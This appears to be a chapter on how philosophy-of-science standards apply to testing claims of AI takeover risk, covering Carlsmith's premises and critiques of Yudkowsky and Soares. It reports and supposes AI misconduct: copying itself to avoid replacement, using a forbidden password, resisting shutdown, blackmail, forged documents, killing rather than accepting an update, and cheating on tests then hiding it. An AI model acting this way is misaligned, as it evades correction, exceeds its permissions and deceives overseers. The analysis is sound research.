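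### Judging a series of theories

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, tried to define when explaining away contrary evidence becomes unacceptable. He knew that good scientists often do it. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain, but they kept the theory until Einstein produced a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* says he thought they were right to keep it, even though Newton's theory turned out to be wrong.

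Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core" of central claims that researchers do not give up easily. Around it is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, calls a programme progressive if it meets two conditions:

1. Each new version predicts some new fact, which we would not have expected without it.
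2. Some of these predictions turn out to be true.

A programme that does not meet both conditions is degenerating. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Lakatos contrasted successes like this with Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, Marxists explained it afterwards, but the explanation did not lead to any surprising new fact.

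By this standard, a believer in AI risk who says that a well-behaved chatbot is hiding its intentions is only protecting her theory, unless she adds a new prediction that other people can check. She might predict, for example, that such models will behave worse when they have reason to think nobody is watching. Sceptics have to meet the same standard. Someone who said that no machine could write a good proof without real understanding, and now says that proofs never required understanding, should also predict something that machines will fail to do.

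Lakatos thought that only a series of theories, not a single theory, can be scientific or unscientific. By that standard, Andreessen should have asked not only for a testable hypothesis but also how the theory of AI risk has changed over the years, and whether the changes led anyone to predict something that nobody else expected.

This standard never allows a final judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a degenerating programme can recover, so we can say only that it seems to be doing badly at the moment. Historians can accept that, but a government that has to decide this year whether to regulate AI may not be able to wait for a trend to emerge.

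### Weighing evidence by degrees

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* takes a more direct line against Popper. Evidence often makes a hypothesis more or less probable without proving or refuting it, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues, so scientists should compare the probabilities of rival explanations. This approach is called Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes. Its central rule is easiest to use with odds:

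odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. Here the rival is that the hypothesis is false.

Suppose someone gives the takeover claim a probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Researchers then put a model in a sealed test environment and see it try to copy itself to another computer to avoid being replaced. This person thinks the attempt had a probability of 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. (All these numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 60% / 20% = 3, so the odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

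If the model had not tried to copy itself, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.8, or one half. Her odds would have fallen to 1 to 18, and her probability to about 5%. She cannot treat both results as confirmation. Before the experiment, she should expect to see the copying with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. The average of her two possible conclusions, weighted by how likely she is to reach each, is

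0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 10%,

which is where she started. If one result would raise her confidence, the other has to lower it.

By the Bayesian standard, a claim is testable if some possible observation would be more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. The takeover claim can meet this standard without giving a date. The Bayesian rule also explains why Popper was right to admire risky predictions, which are unlikely to come true if the claim is false. If the probability of the copying, assuming the claim is false, had been only 0.01, the likelihood ratio would have been 60, and the same person's confidence in the claim would have risen from 10% to 87%.

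A common complaint is that people begin with different probabilities. With a likelihood ratio of 3, someone who starts at 1% ends at about 3%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 75%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that human estimates of this risk vary widely. It put a question from a survey of AI researchers to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. But we might expect models that learned from much the same text to agree, so their agreement doesn't establish which probability people should start with.

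People who disagree about the probability of takeover can still agree that an experiment multiplies the odds by 3, so their different starting points matter less than they seem to. The bigger problem is that nobody has a reliable way to estimate the 0.6 and the 0.2. The standard is also very easy to meet, since an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1.01 counts as a test even though it would barely change anyone's estimate of the probability.

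### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks that a likelihood ratio leaves out how hard the researchers tried to discover that they were wrong. For Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data support a hypothesis only if two things are true:

1. The hypothesis agrees with the data.
2. If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have agreed with the data so well.

A hypothesis that meets both conditions has passed a severe test. Mayo (2018) illustrates this with her own weight. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three good scales. Their readings agree closely, and all rise by three pounds when she holds three copies of her one-pound book. When she comes home, all three show a gain of at least four pounds and still weigh the books correctly. It would be very strange if all the scales had gone wrong in the same way, and only for things whose weight she did not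 know. If she had not gained weight, the scales would almost certainly have shown that.

A high likelihood ratio does not guarantee a severe test. Mayo discusses the claim that 90% of swans are white. Seeing one white swan gives this claim an infinite likelihood ratio over the claim that all swans are black, since a white swan would then be impossible. But we have barely tested the 90% figure, because we could easily have seen a white swan if only 30% were white. A researcher could make the same mistake with AI by showing only that a model's behaviour fits a secret plan better than it fits perfect obedience, without considering that the model may have been confused.

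Mayo also wants to know what else the researchers tried. Suppose a harmless model has a 2% chance of giving an alarming answer to any one prompt. If researchers try fifty prompts, the chance of at least one alarming answer is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If they publish only the alarming answer, readers will think the model failed a demanding test, even though a harmless model would probably fail it too.

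A careful Bayesian would handle this case by insisting on seeing all fifty results. Mayo's objection is harder to answer when researchers invent a hypothesis to fit data they have already seen. Such a hypothesis can make the data certain, which gives it the highest possible likelihood. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that contrived hypotheses like this should start with a low probability. That is reasonable, but it requires someone to notice that the hypothesis is contrived.

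Severity works better for small, definite claims than for large theories. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) describes an objection along these lines. If a theory passes only when all its parts pass, each extra part makes it less likely that we will see all the results we need. This objection applies to the takeover claim because it has many parts.

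*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) raises another difficulty, which is that there is no general way to work out how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were false. The takeover claim could be false because developers learn to control their systems, because progress in AI stalls, or because governments ban the most dangerous projects. Each possibility would lead us to expect different behaviour from the models we can test now. This is why the 0.2 in the Bayesian example was hard to justify.

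### Four kinds of untestability

All these standards assume that somebody can make the observation, but often nobody can. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, introduced the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can put to science but that science cannot answer.

A reader, whom RationalWiki's *Trans science* identifies as Harvey Brooks, replied in a letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*. He found the idea useful but thought that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutions of science inherently cannot answer with questions that scientists do not yet know enough to answer. For claims about AI, we also need to separate tests that cost too much from tests that are too dangerous.

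A claim is **untestable in principle** if no observation could count for or against it. An example is the claim that a superintelligence already runs the world and hides so well that everything looks exactly as it would without one. We should be slow to put other claims in this category. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever know what the stars are made of, but within thirty years astronomers were finding out from their light. Edge's *The Unknown and The Unknowable* argues that nobody can prove a scientific question unanswerable, because such proofs exist only in mathematics.

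A claim can be untestable with present means but testable later. If the earth goes round the sun, as Copernicus argued in a book published in 1543, the nearer stars should seem to move slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Nobody detected this movement until 1838, when telescopes and measuring techniques had become good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that astronomers had accepted long before then that the earth moves. They did not need this test to decide. Someone who wants to know whether an AI model has hidden goals may likewise have to wait for better instruments or look for other evidence.

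Weinberg's best-known example of a question that is impractical to test is the effect of low-dose radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to what regulators allowed people to receive in a year, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting a rise that small would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at the 60% level.

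Researchers could use a dose thirty times higher and need only about 10 million mice, because the number needed falls roughly with the square of the size of the effect. But they would then have to assume that small doses work in the same way as large ones, which is part of what they wanted to find out.

Weinberg's other example was a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Engineers listed the ways components could fail, combined the failure rates, and estimated the chance of such an accident at about one in ten million per reactor per year. To check this directly, someone would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even then, we would expect only one accident, with about a 37% chance of seeing none. Weinberg also distrusted the calculation because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Anyone who multiplies probabilities along a list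 of steps to AI takeover has the same difficulty.

But he thought scientists could still study part of the subject. The experts all agreed that if every safety rod in a certain type of reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, there would be a catastrophe unless engineers had added other protection. They disagreed only about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Similarly, researchers may be able to find out what an AI system would do if it escaped its developers' control, even if they cannot say how likely it is to escape.

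The direct test of the takeover claim is to build a superintelligence and see whether it takes over. No amount of money would make that test safe, whereas someone with enough money could in theory buy 8 billion mice.

### What untestability says about belief

According to Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction of his reasoning, Andreessen also thinks the argument for AI catastrophe contradicts itself and concludes that it is unfounded speculation. Even if he were right that the argument is unfalsifiable, that would not make it false.

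Under Bayes' rule, if every possible observation is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is always 1 and the claim's probability does not change. The lack of a test is therefore not evidence that the claim is false. If it counted against the claim, it would also count against the claim's denial, since no observation would favour that either.

An untested claim can even be probable. Mayo notes that physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they regarded its existence as well tested, around 2012. They had good reason to think so, because the theory that predicted it had already passed many other tests.

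Nobody has a theory of superintelligence with a record like that. Someone who is 99% sure of an AI takeover, or 99.9% sure that it won't happen, therefore has to explain where that confidence comes from. The objection that such claims can't be tested is a reason for both to be less certain.

There is an exception for claims that, if true, should have produced evidence by now. A man who says he can read minds, but only when no sceptic is watching, has made his claim hard to test. We are right to trust him less, because if he had the power, we would expect him to have shown it under fair conditions. Something similar is true of AI if a coming takeover would give us signs in advance. In that case, years of careful looking without finding any should make us less worried. Otherwise, we learn very little from their absence.

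### The takeover claim by each standard

| Standard | What it demands | Verdict on "some AI system will one day take control permanently" |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | The claim rules out something we could observe | Fails as worded, but passes with a date and a clear definition of "take control" |
| Duhem and Quine | We test a claim together with other assumptions, never alone | Testable only alongside assumptions about how such a system would behave beforehand |
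| Lakatos | Revisions of the theory predict new facts, and some of them prove true | No verdict on the claim alone; it depends on the record of the theory behind it |
| Bayes | Some observation is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false | Passes, but the weight of any evidence depends on probabilities that people have to guess |
| Mayo | The claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false | The whole claim has not passed one, though some of its parts could |

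## Stating a risk claim so that it could turn out wrong

Giving the takeover claim a date would make it falsifiable, but in 2035 people could still disagree about whether a takeover had happened. Many claims about AI risk are vague in several ways. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, notes that analyses of catastrophic AI risk usually convey uncertainty by telling stories or exploring several scenarios. This makes it hard to use the analyses to set a limit on acceptable risk or choose between policies, and it also makes their claims hard to test.

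### From a slogan to a measurable claim

Take the claim "advanced AI will seek power". Before anyone can test it, someone has to specify:

1. which systems it is about
2. what they will do
3. under what conditions
4. how often, or on what scale
5. by when
6. what observation would count against it.

"Advanced" has to mean something we can measure without looking at whether the model seeks power. If it means "capable enough to seek power", a model that doesn't seek power won't count as advanced, so no result could prove the claim wrong. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers a better starting point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.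 A system with this understanding could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could, and would use that knowledge in its plans.

To test models that exist now, we can lower the level of ability the claim requires. It would then cover models that can finish at least half of a published set of programming tasks without help, where each task takes a skilled person a day, and that can explain what extra access to a computer network would let them do.

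Carlsmith uses "power" for whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. That definition is too broad for anyone to count instances of power, so we need a specific example. Suppose a model uses an administrator's password that it was told not to use and does not need for its task. People who disagree about whether a machine can want anything can still read the logs and agree on whether it used the password.

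The conditions matter because either side could otherwise use them to explain away the result. Suppose researchers give each model 400 different office tasks on a simulated company network, and the password is in a file that the model has to open. They tell it to use only its own account. They have checked that it can complete every task that way, and nobody has told it to succeed by any means necessary. A believer then can't say that a model left the password alone because it had no opportunity to take it, and a sceptic can't say that a model took it because of the instructions.

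The usual argument for power-seeking, called instrumental convergence, is that power helps with almost any goal. Svarc points out in *Defending Alignment* that this doesn't show how much power AI systems will pursue, or what they would give up for it. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always better for him. Svarc argues that a case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim: for a wide range of goals, an AI's best way to get what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity. A model occasionally taking a password supports the weaker claim but is hardly evidence for the stronger one. We therefore need to put a number in our claim, and we can choose 5% of tasks.

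"Will" sets no time limit, and "AI" could mean one system or all of them. We can specify that the claim applies to at least half of the models released in 2027 that meet the capability requirement. If no model meets the requirement, the claim is untested, which is different from having passed a test.

Finally, we have to decide what would count against it. A model that uses the password 5% of the time should do so in about 20 of the 400 tasks. The chance that it would do so in ten or fewer is only about 1%, so we can treat such a result as a failure. The whole claim now reads:

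> This claim covers models released in 2027 that can finish most day-long programming tasks in a published set and that understand what extra network access would let them do. We predict that at least half of these models will use a forbidden administrator password in 5% or more of office tasks that do not require it. We will reject the claim if more than half of them use the password in ten or fewer of 400 such tasks.

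The numbers are only an example, and anyone who disagrees with 5% can propose another figure before the test. Researchers could similarly restate a claim about models resisting shutdown.

The new claim is much narrower than the slogan, so testing it can't settle whether a superintelligence would seek power or whether models will ever take over anything. We can get closer to what people fear by predicting a larger event. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from the LessWrong community, suggests that people with rival views might agree that an AI would acquire $100 million of illicit computing resources before any catastrophe. Carlsmith's example of high-impact power-seeking is more than $1 trillion of damage, about as much as six Hurricane Katrinas. We would learn more from such events than from a stolen password, but we can't stage them and hope never to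 observe them.

### Dividing a large claim into premises

The claim "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070" has to be split up before it can go through this procedure, because its parts need different kinds of evidence. Carlsmith divided it into six premises and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true. He calls the systems that concern him APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

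| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
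| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not say there which premises he had changed his mind about. He never put much weight on the exact figure. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

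The division is more useful than the total, because people can investigate each premise separately. Economists can study the incentives in premise 2, and engineers can study how hard it is to train a system that doesn't seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) took this approach, restating Carlsmith's argument as a set of related claims and looking at the evidence for each. One of these claims was that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

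Not all of the premises can be tested as written. Carlsmith admits that he did not state them precisely enough for a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen. He invited others to make them more precise, but warned that too much precision may leave out scenarios that matter. Premise 4 comes closest to being testable, since it specifies a kind of system, a behaviour, an amount of damage and a date. Someone would still have to judge whether the damage came from the systems' objectives or from careless operators. Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering jobs without giving a way to measure difficulty. Premise 6 is partly a value judgement. Someone who expects AI systems to create a wonderful future without us could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth, and no experiment would show that they were wrong to reject it.

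### The trouble with multiplying

If we multiply enough probabilities, almost any conclusion will look unlikely. Suppose someone is reluctant to give any premise more than 80%. An argument with two premises will then get at most 64%, and the same argument divided into ten premises will get at most about 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

People may also fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the time we reach premise 5, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, although almost everyone had a reason to prevent it. Things are probably going badly in that world, so anyone who pictures today's world when estimating premise 5 will choose too low a number.

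A further problem is that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this, calls his estimate a lower bound, and says he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the premises.

Some readers thought there was a more basic problem. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum discussion of Carlsmith's report, pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster means being 95% confident that it won't happen, which seemed like a lot of confidence. The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, worried that the framing would lead readers to underestimate the risk. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while Lifland would rather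 ask what has to go right for us to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. He compares this to a concern of Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to picture many separate routes to disaster than one route with many steps.

Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim in one piece can hide how much has to happen for it to be true. Some events do need many conditions, and a bias in one method of estimation does not make another method better. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises and got 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, which is again about 5%. He also rewrote it in terms of things going well and estimated about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He conceded that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Giving the two versions to different people who had not seen his numbers would have been more informative.

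He is right that we should not stop dividing claims into parts. The objection is a reason to distrust the total, but it does not make the premises harder to test. It also applies to critics who divide a story about catastrophe into a dozen steps and present the tiny product of the steps' probabilities as evidence of safety. They need to show that catastrophe requires every step.

### Listing the ways to survive

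Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. Their argument for catastrophe has only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, at least one of these premises must be false. They describe four ways this could happen:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
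- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They treat these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. To estimate the risk, they multiply the probabilities that each layer fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Someone who gives each layer 50% gets 6.25%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper mistakenly describes this as the difference in their estimates of survival, which are 34% and 99.99% and so differ only by a factor of about three.)

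Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least 5%. If there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus will save us, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the total risk below 5%, we would then have to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes that this reverses the usual reasoning, in which we assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong. The reversal helps with testing because optimists now have to state claims that could be wrong. If someone expects a ban to save us, for example, we can ask which governments will adopt it and by what date. But assuming destruction is not evidence that it is likely. Svarc complains that Cappelen and colleagues never give a concrete account of how a conflict between humans and AI would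 end in our destruction. He points out that countries have conflicting goals too, and that we would want to hear about their weapons and who controls them before concluding that countries will destroy humanity.

Another philosopher, Leonard Dung, objects that the list may be incomplete. Many powerful AI systems, some of them beyond human control, might keep one another in check so that none could take over. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight, but people wouldn't be detecting or disabling anything. If the list leaves out a way of surviving, we will overestimate the risk. Adding an "anything else" category doesn't help much, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

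Dung concludes that the survival method gives an upper bound on the risk, while an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it may leave out ways for things to go wrong. He recommends using both. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle and are willing to add a fifth story, about AI systems that restrain one another. (If it had a 50% chance of working when the others failed, it would cut the 6.25% estimate to about 3%.) But they doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason not on the list. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is.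 We know why people miss parties because we have seen it happen many times, but nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives superintelligence.

Both methods produce a figure of about 5%, but this isn't agreement, because the figures are for different events. Carlsmith's covers the period up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith would count it if people had permanently lost power against their will. Dung's check cannot work until both figures are for the same event.

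### Doing without the word "AGI"

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. If AGI is an illusion, a claim like "AGI will escape human control" doesn't refer to anything definite, so nothing we observe could show it to be false.

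The simplest reply to Mueller's objection is to stop using the term "AGI". Carlsmith did so four years earlier. He complained that some people use it to mean little more than "you know, the big AI thing", and defined the systems he was writing about by what they can do. The password claim doesn't need the term either. Anyone who makes a claim about AGI can try to rewrite it in terms of capabilities, and if they can't, Mueller's objection still applies to that claim.

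A list of capabilities can also be vague. Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise, because the skills that bring power change with society and technology. A better definition would not answer all of Mueller's objections. He told Georgia Tech that computer scientists are often poor judges of the social and political implications of technology, which is a reason to ask political scientists and historians about premise 5.

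### Precise questions that miss the point

A definition can also be too narrow. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked whether there would be "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. So that people could agree on the answer, it defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Carlsmith reported a forecast of 54% in April 2021. By the time Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the forecast had risen to 96%, with more than 1,300 forecasters taking part.

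Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% forecast, which at face value would be a good reason for governments to make the arrival of human-level AI a global priority. But they thought the definition of human-level AI was so weak that the forecast meant little for policy. They argued that we cannot even tell from exam results whether AI will replace workers. They would prefer forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or military spending, though they admit that these are harder to define and measure.

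The password claim could have the same fault. We chose it because it is easy to count, but it may have little to do with whether a much more capable system would seize control. We could check this by asking believers and sceptics, before the test, how much each possible result would change their minds. If no result would matter to either side, the claim is precise but doesn't address the risk they disagree about.

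### What "permanent" means

Definitions of existential catastrophe usually include a loss that lasts forever. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains why this causes trouble. To say that humanity has permanently lost its potential is to say that

there is a time *t* such that, at every time after *t*, humanity has not recovered.

No finite set of observations can confirm the claim, because recovery could still come later. If we leave *t* open, no finite set can refute it either, since the permanent loss might begin after our records end. If someone names the date of the loss, a later recovery would refute the claim.

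"Potential" is no easier to define. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. If our potential depends on the best future still open to us, then even a dictatorship would in a sense leave it intact, because the dictator could always choose to make the world wonderful, however unlikely that is. We could use the expected value of the future instead, but then learning that the universe is smaller than we thought might count as an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves the problem unsolved.

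To make the claim testable, we can replace "permanent" with a fixed period. Courts can't wait forever to see whether a missing person comes home, so in many countries they can declare the person dead after a set number of years. Very occasionally, the person turns up alive. Similarly, we could say that humanity has permanently lost control if, for fifty years, no government or other human institution has been able to shut down or overrule the AI systems that run its armed forces and its economy. People would have to wait fifty years for a result, and some of them would have to be alive and free to check. The definition would also wrongly count a loss that ended after sixty years as permanent.

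## Finding predictions that separate a risk claim from its rivals

An observation made before we know how AI turns out can help test a claim about its risks, but only if the observation is more probable under one theory than under its rivals. Most of what we see AI do fails this condition. For example, we would expect a chatbot to politely help someone write a letter whether AI will always be harmless or will become very dangerous in ten years.

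### What a quiet year tells us

Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe every year, and a rival theory gives 0.01%. A quiet year, one without a catastrophe, has a probability of 98% on the first theory and 99.99% on the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.9999, or about 0.98, so each quiet year lowers the odds of the dangerous theory by about 2%. To lower them tenfold, we need

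ln 10 / ln(0.9999 / 0.98) ≈ 115 quiet years.

Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the odds of the dangerous theory by only 18%. If that theory is true, the chance of getting through 115 years without a catastrophe is only about 10%, so waiting is a slow and risky test. A single observation three times as probable on one theory as on the other would shift the odds as much as about 55 years without a catastrophe.

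Most people who fear AI think the danger begins once AI is capable enough to take over, rather than being the same every year. If the first theory puts all the danger after that threshold, then under that theory a quiet year before the threshold has a probability of 100%, and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9999. Each quiet year before the threshold then favours the dangerous theory, but so slightly that ten thousand of them would not quite triple its odds. So "nothing has gone wrong so far" doesn't count against this theory unless the people who hold it have said where the threshold is and we have passed it.

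The calculation above doesn't need a correction for the fact that nobody could look back on a year in which everyone died. Some people think this fact makes quiet years even weaker evidence, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow*, argues against the claim that it biases estimates of risk from the historical record. In January, nobody could be certain of being alive in December, so when we survive, we should become slightly less confident in a theory that made survival less likely.

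### Can data settle the question at all?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* generalizes the problem with quiet years. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the earth without having seen it happen, because each measurement of an orbit narrows the estimate, whatever they believed before. With AI, the essay argues, the theory that predicts disaster and the theory that predicts safety both fit everything that has happened so far, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and people keep the opinions they started with. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would not change this.

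It adds that new evidence may drive people further apart. Its example starts from two pictures of superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will die anyway if we do nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked this reasoning with a parable about people who welcome an incoming asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. Now suppose a new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. Someone with the asteroid picture may conclude that AI is outrunning our ability to control it, so the risk has gone up. Someone with the surgery picture may see a warning that will finally get governments to act, so the risk has gone down. (The essay uses the two men as illustrations and does not claim to speak for them.)

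The essay models the gap between two such camps as a random walk, in which each observation moves the camps one step closer or one step further apart. If they start 20 steps apart and 40% of observations widen the gap, they will take about 100 observations on average to agree. At 49%, they will take about 1,000. Above 50%, they may never agree.

The mathematics is fine, but it assumes that the theories agree about everything we can observe before the catastrophe. The essay does not show that this is true of theories about AI, and the argument fails for any pair of theories that disagree about something we could see earlier. It fails even for the essay's own example, in which the two camps read the security flaws differently because they disagree about what governments will do next. Each camp could say how likely it is that, within a year, a major government will forbid companies to release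 such models until outsiders have tested them. Whether a government does so would then separate the camps, at least on this point.

The essay's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on an event that would have to come before the catastrophe, as sustained spread from person to person has to come before a pandemic, and on what seeing it would mean. If one camp would treat an AI's first large theft of computing power as a step towards disaster and the other as a useful warning, the theft would only increase their disagreement.

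### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that one prominent theory of catastrophe offers no such earlier observation. They are criticizing Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they consider the closest thing to a standard case for catastrophe. All three critics co-founded Mechanize, an AI start-up. Stopping the development of superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, would probably be bad for the company. This commercial interest in the book being wrong is a good reason to check the paper's claims, but it doesn't refute them.

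The book's theory is that training an AI to be helpful will produce a mixture of strange drives that lead to helpful behaviour under familiar conditions and to something else under new ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having surviving descendants but gave us a taste for sweet food and an interest in sex, and we went on to invent ice cream and birth control. They think a superintelligence with such drives would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

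Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand the superintelligence itself as proof, but they argue that if the theory makes "no testable predictions about earlier systems", it is unfalsifiable in practice.

They also suggest that the theory ought to predict that we would already catch AI plotting to kill everyone. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it doing so. This is weak evidence against the theory because, as S.K. points out in a line-by-line reply to the essay on LessWrong, no existing AI could survive without people or take over from them, so it would gain nothing by trying. A theory that AI will turn against us once it can win doesn't predict that it will try when it is bound to lose.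 But this defence only shows that the theory doesn't make the failed prediction, and Yudkowsky and Soares still need a prediction that would test it.

Barnett and colleagues then compare a friendly AI to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. She could be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should think so without specific evidence. They are right that a suspicion needs a reason. But we trust the colleague because people have shared food at work countless times and almost never poisoned anyone, and we have no such experience with superintelligence. Also, nobody trained her by rewarding her each time she brought cookies. Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendly talk because developers trained it until it talked that way. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, they add that an AI that acts nice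 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice.

If friendly behaviour is only weak evidence, anyone who treats unfriendly behaviour as much stronger evidence needs to explain why. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith says that people who worry about AI often try to "have the evidence both ways". For example, they took the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a sign that alignment is hard, but did not take the scarcity of such incidents since then as a sign that it is easy.

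Yudkowsky and Soares count at least one experimental result as good news. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Nazis and misbehave in other ways. This suggests that bad behaviours go together, so good ones might too, and developers who trained one good behaviour might get others as well. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this a positive update, "albeit a minor one". But they apply it mainly to weak AI systems, and say it matters little for superintelligence, because a model can have a concept of goodness without being moved by it. The result therefore barely affects their claim about superintelligence, which is the one people most want to test.

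### Alien drives or human drives

The nearest thing to a prediction about existing models is also in the supplement. *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* accepts that most models are helpful to most users most of the time. An AI that really wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would both behave well in ordinary cases, so we have to look at unusual ones. It lists six:

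- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In an invented scenario, nine out of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person rather than accept an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated where it was harder to notice.
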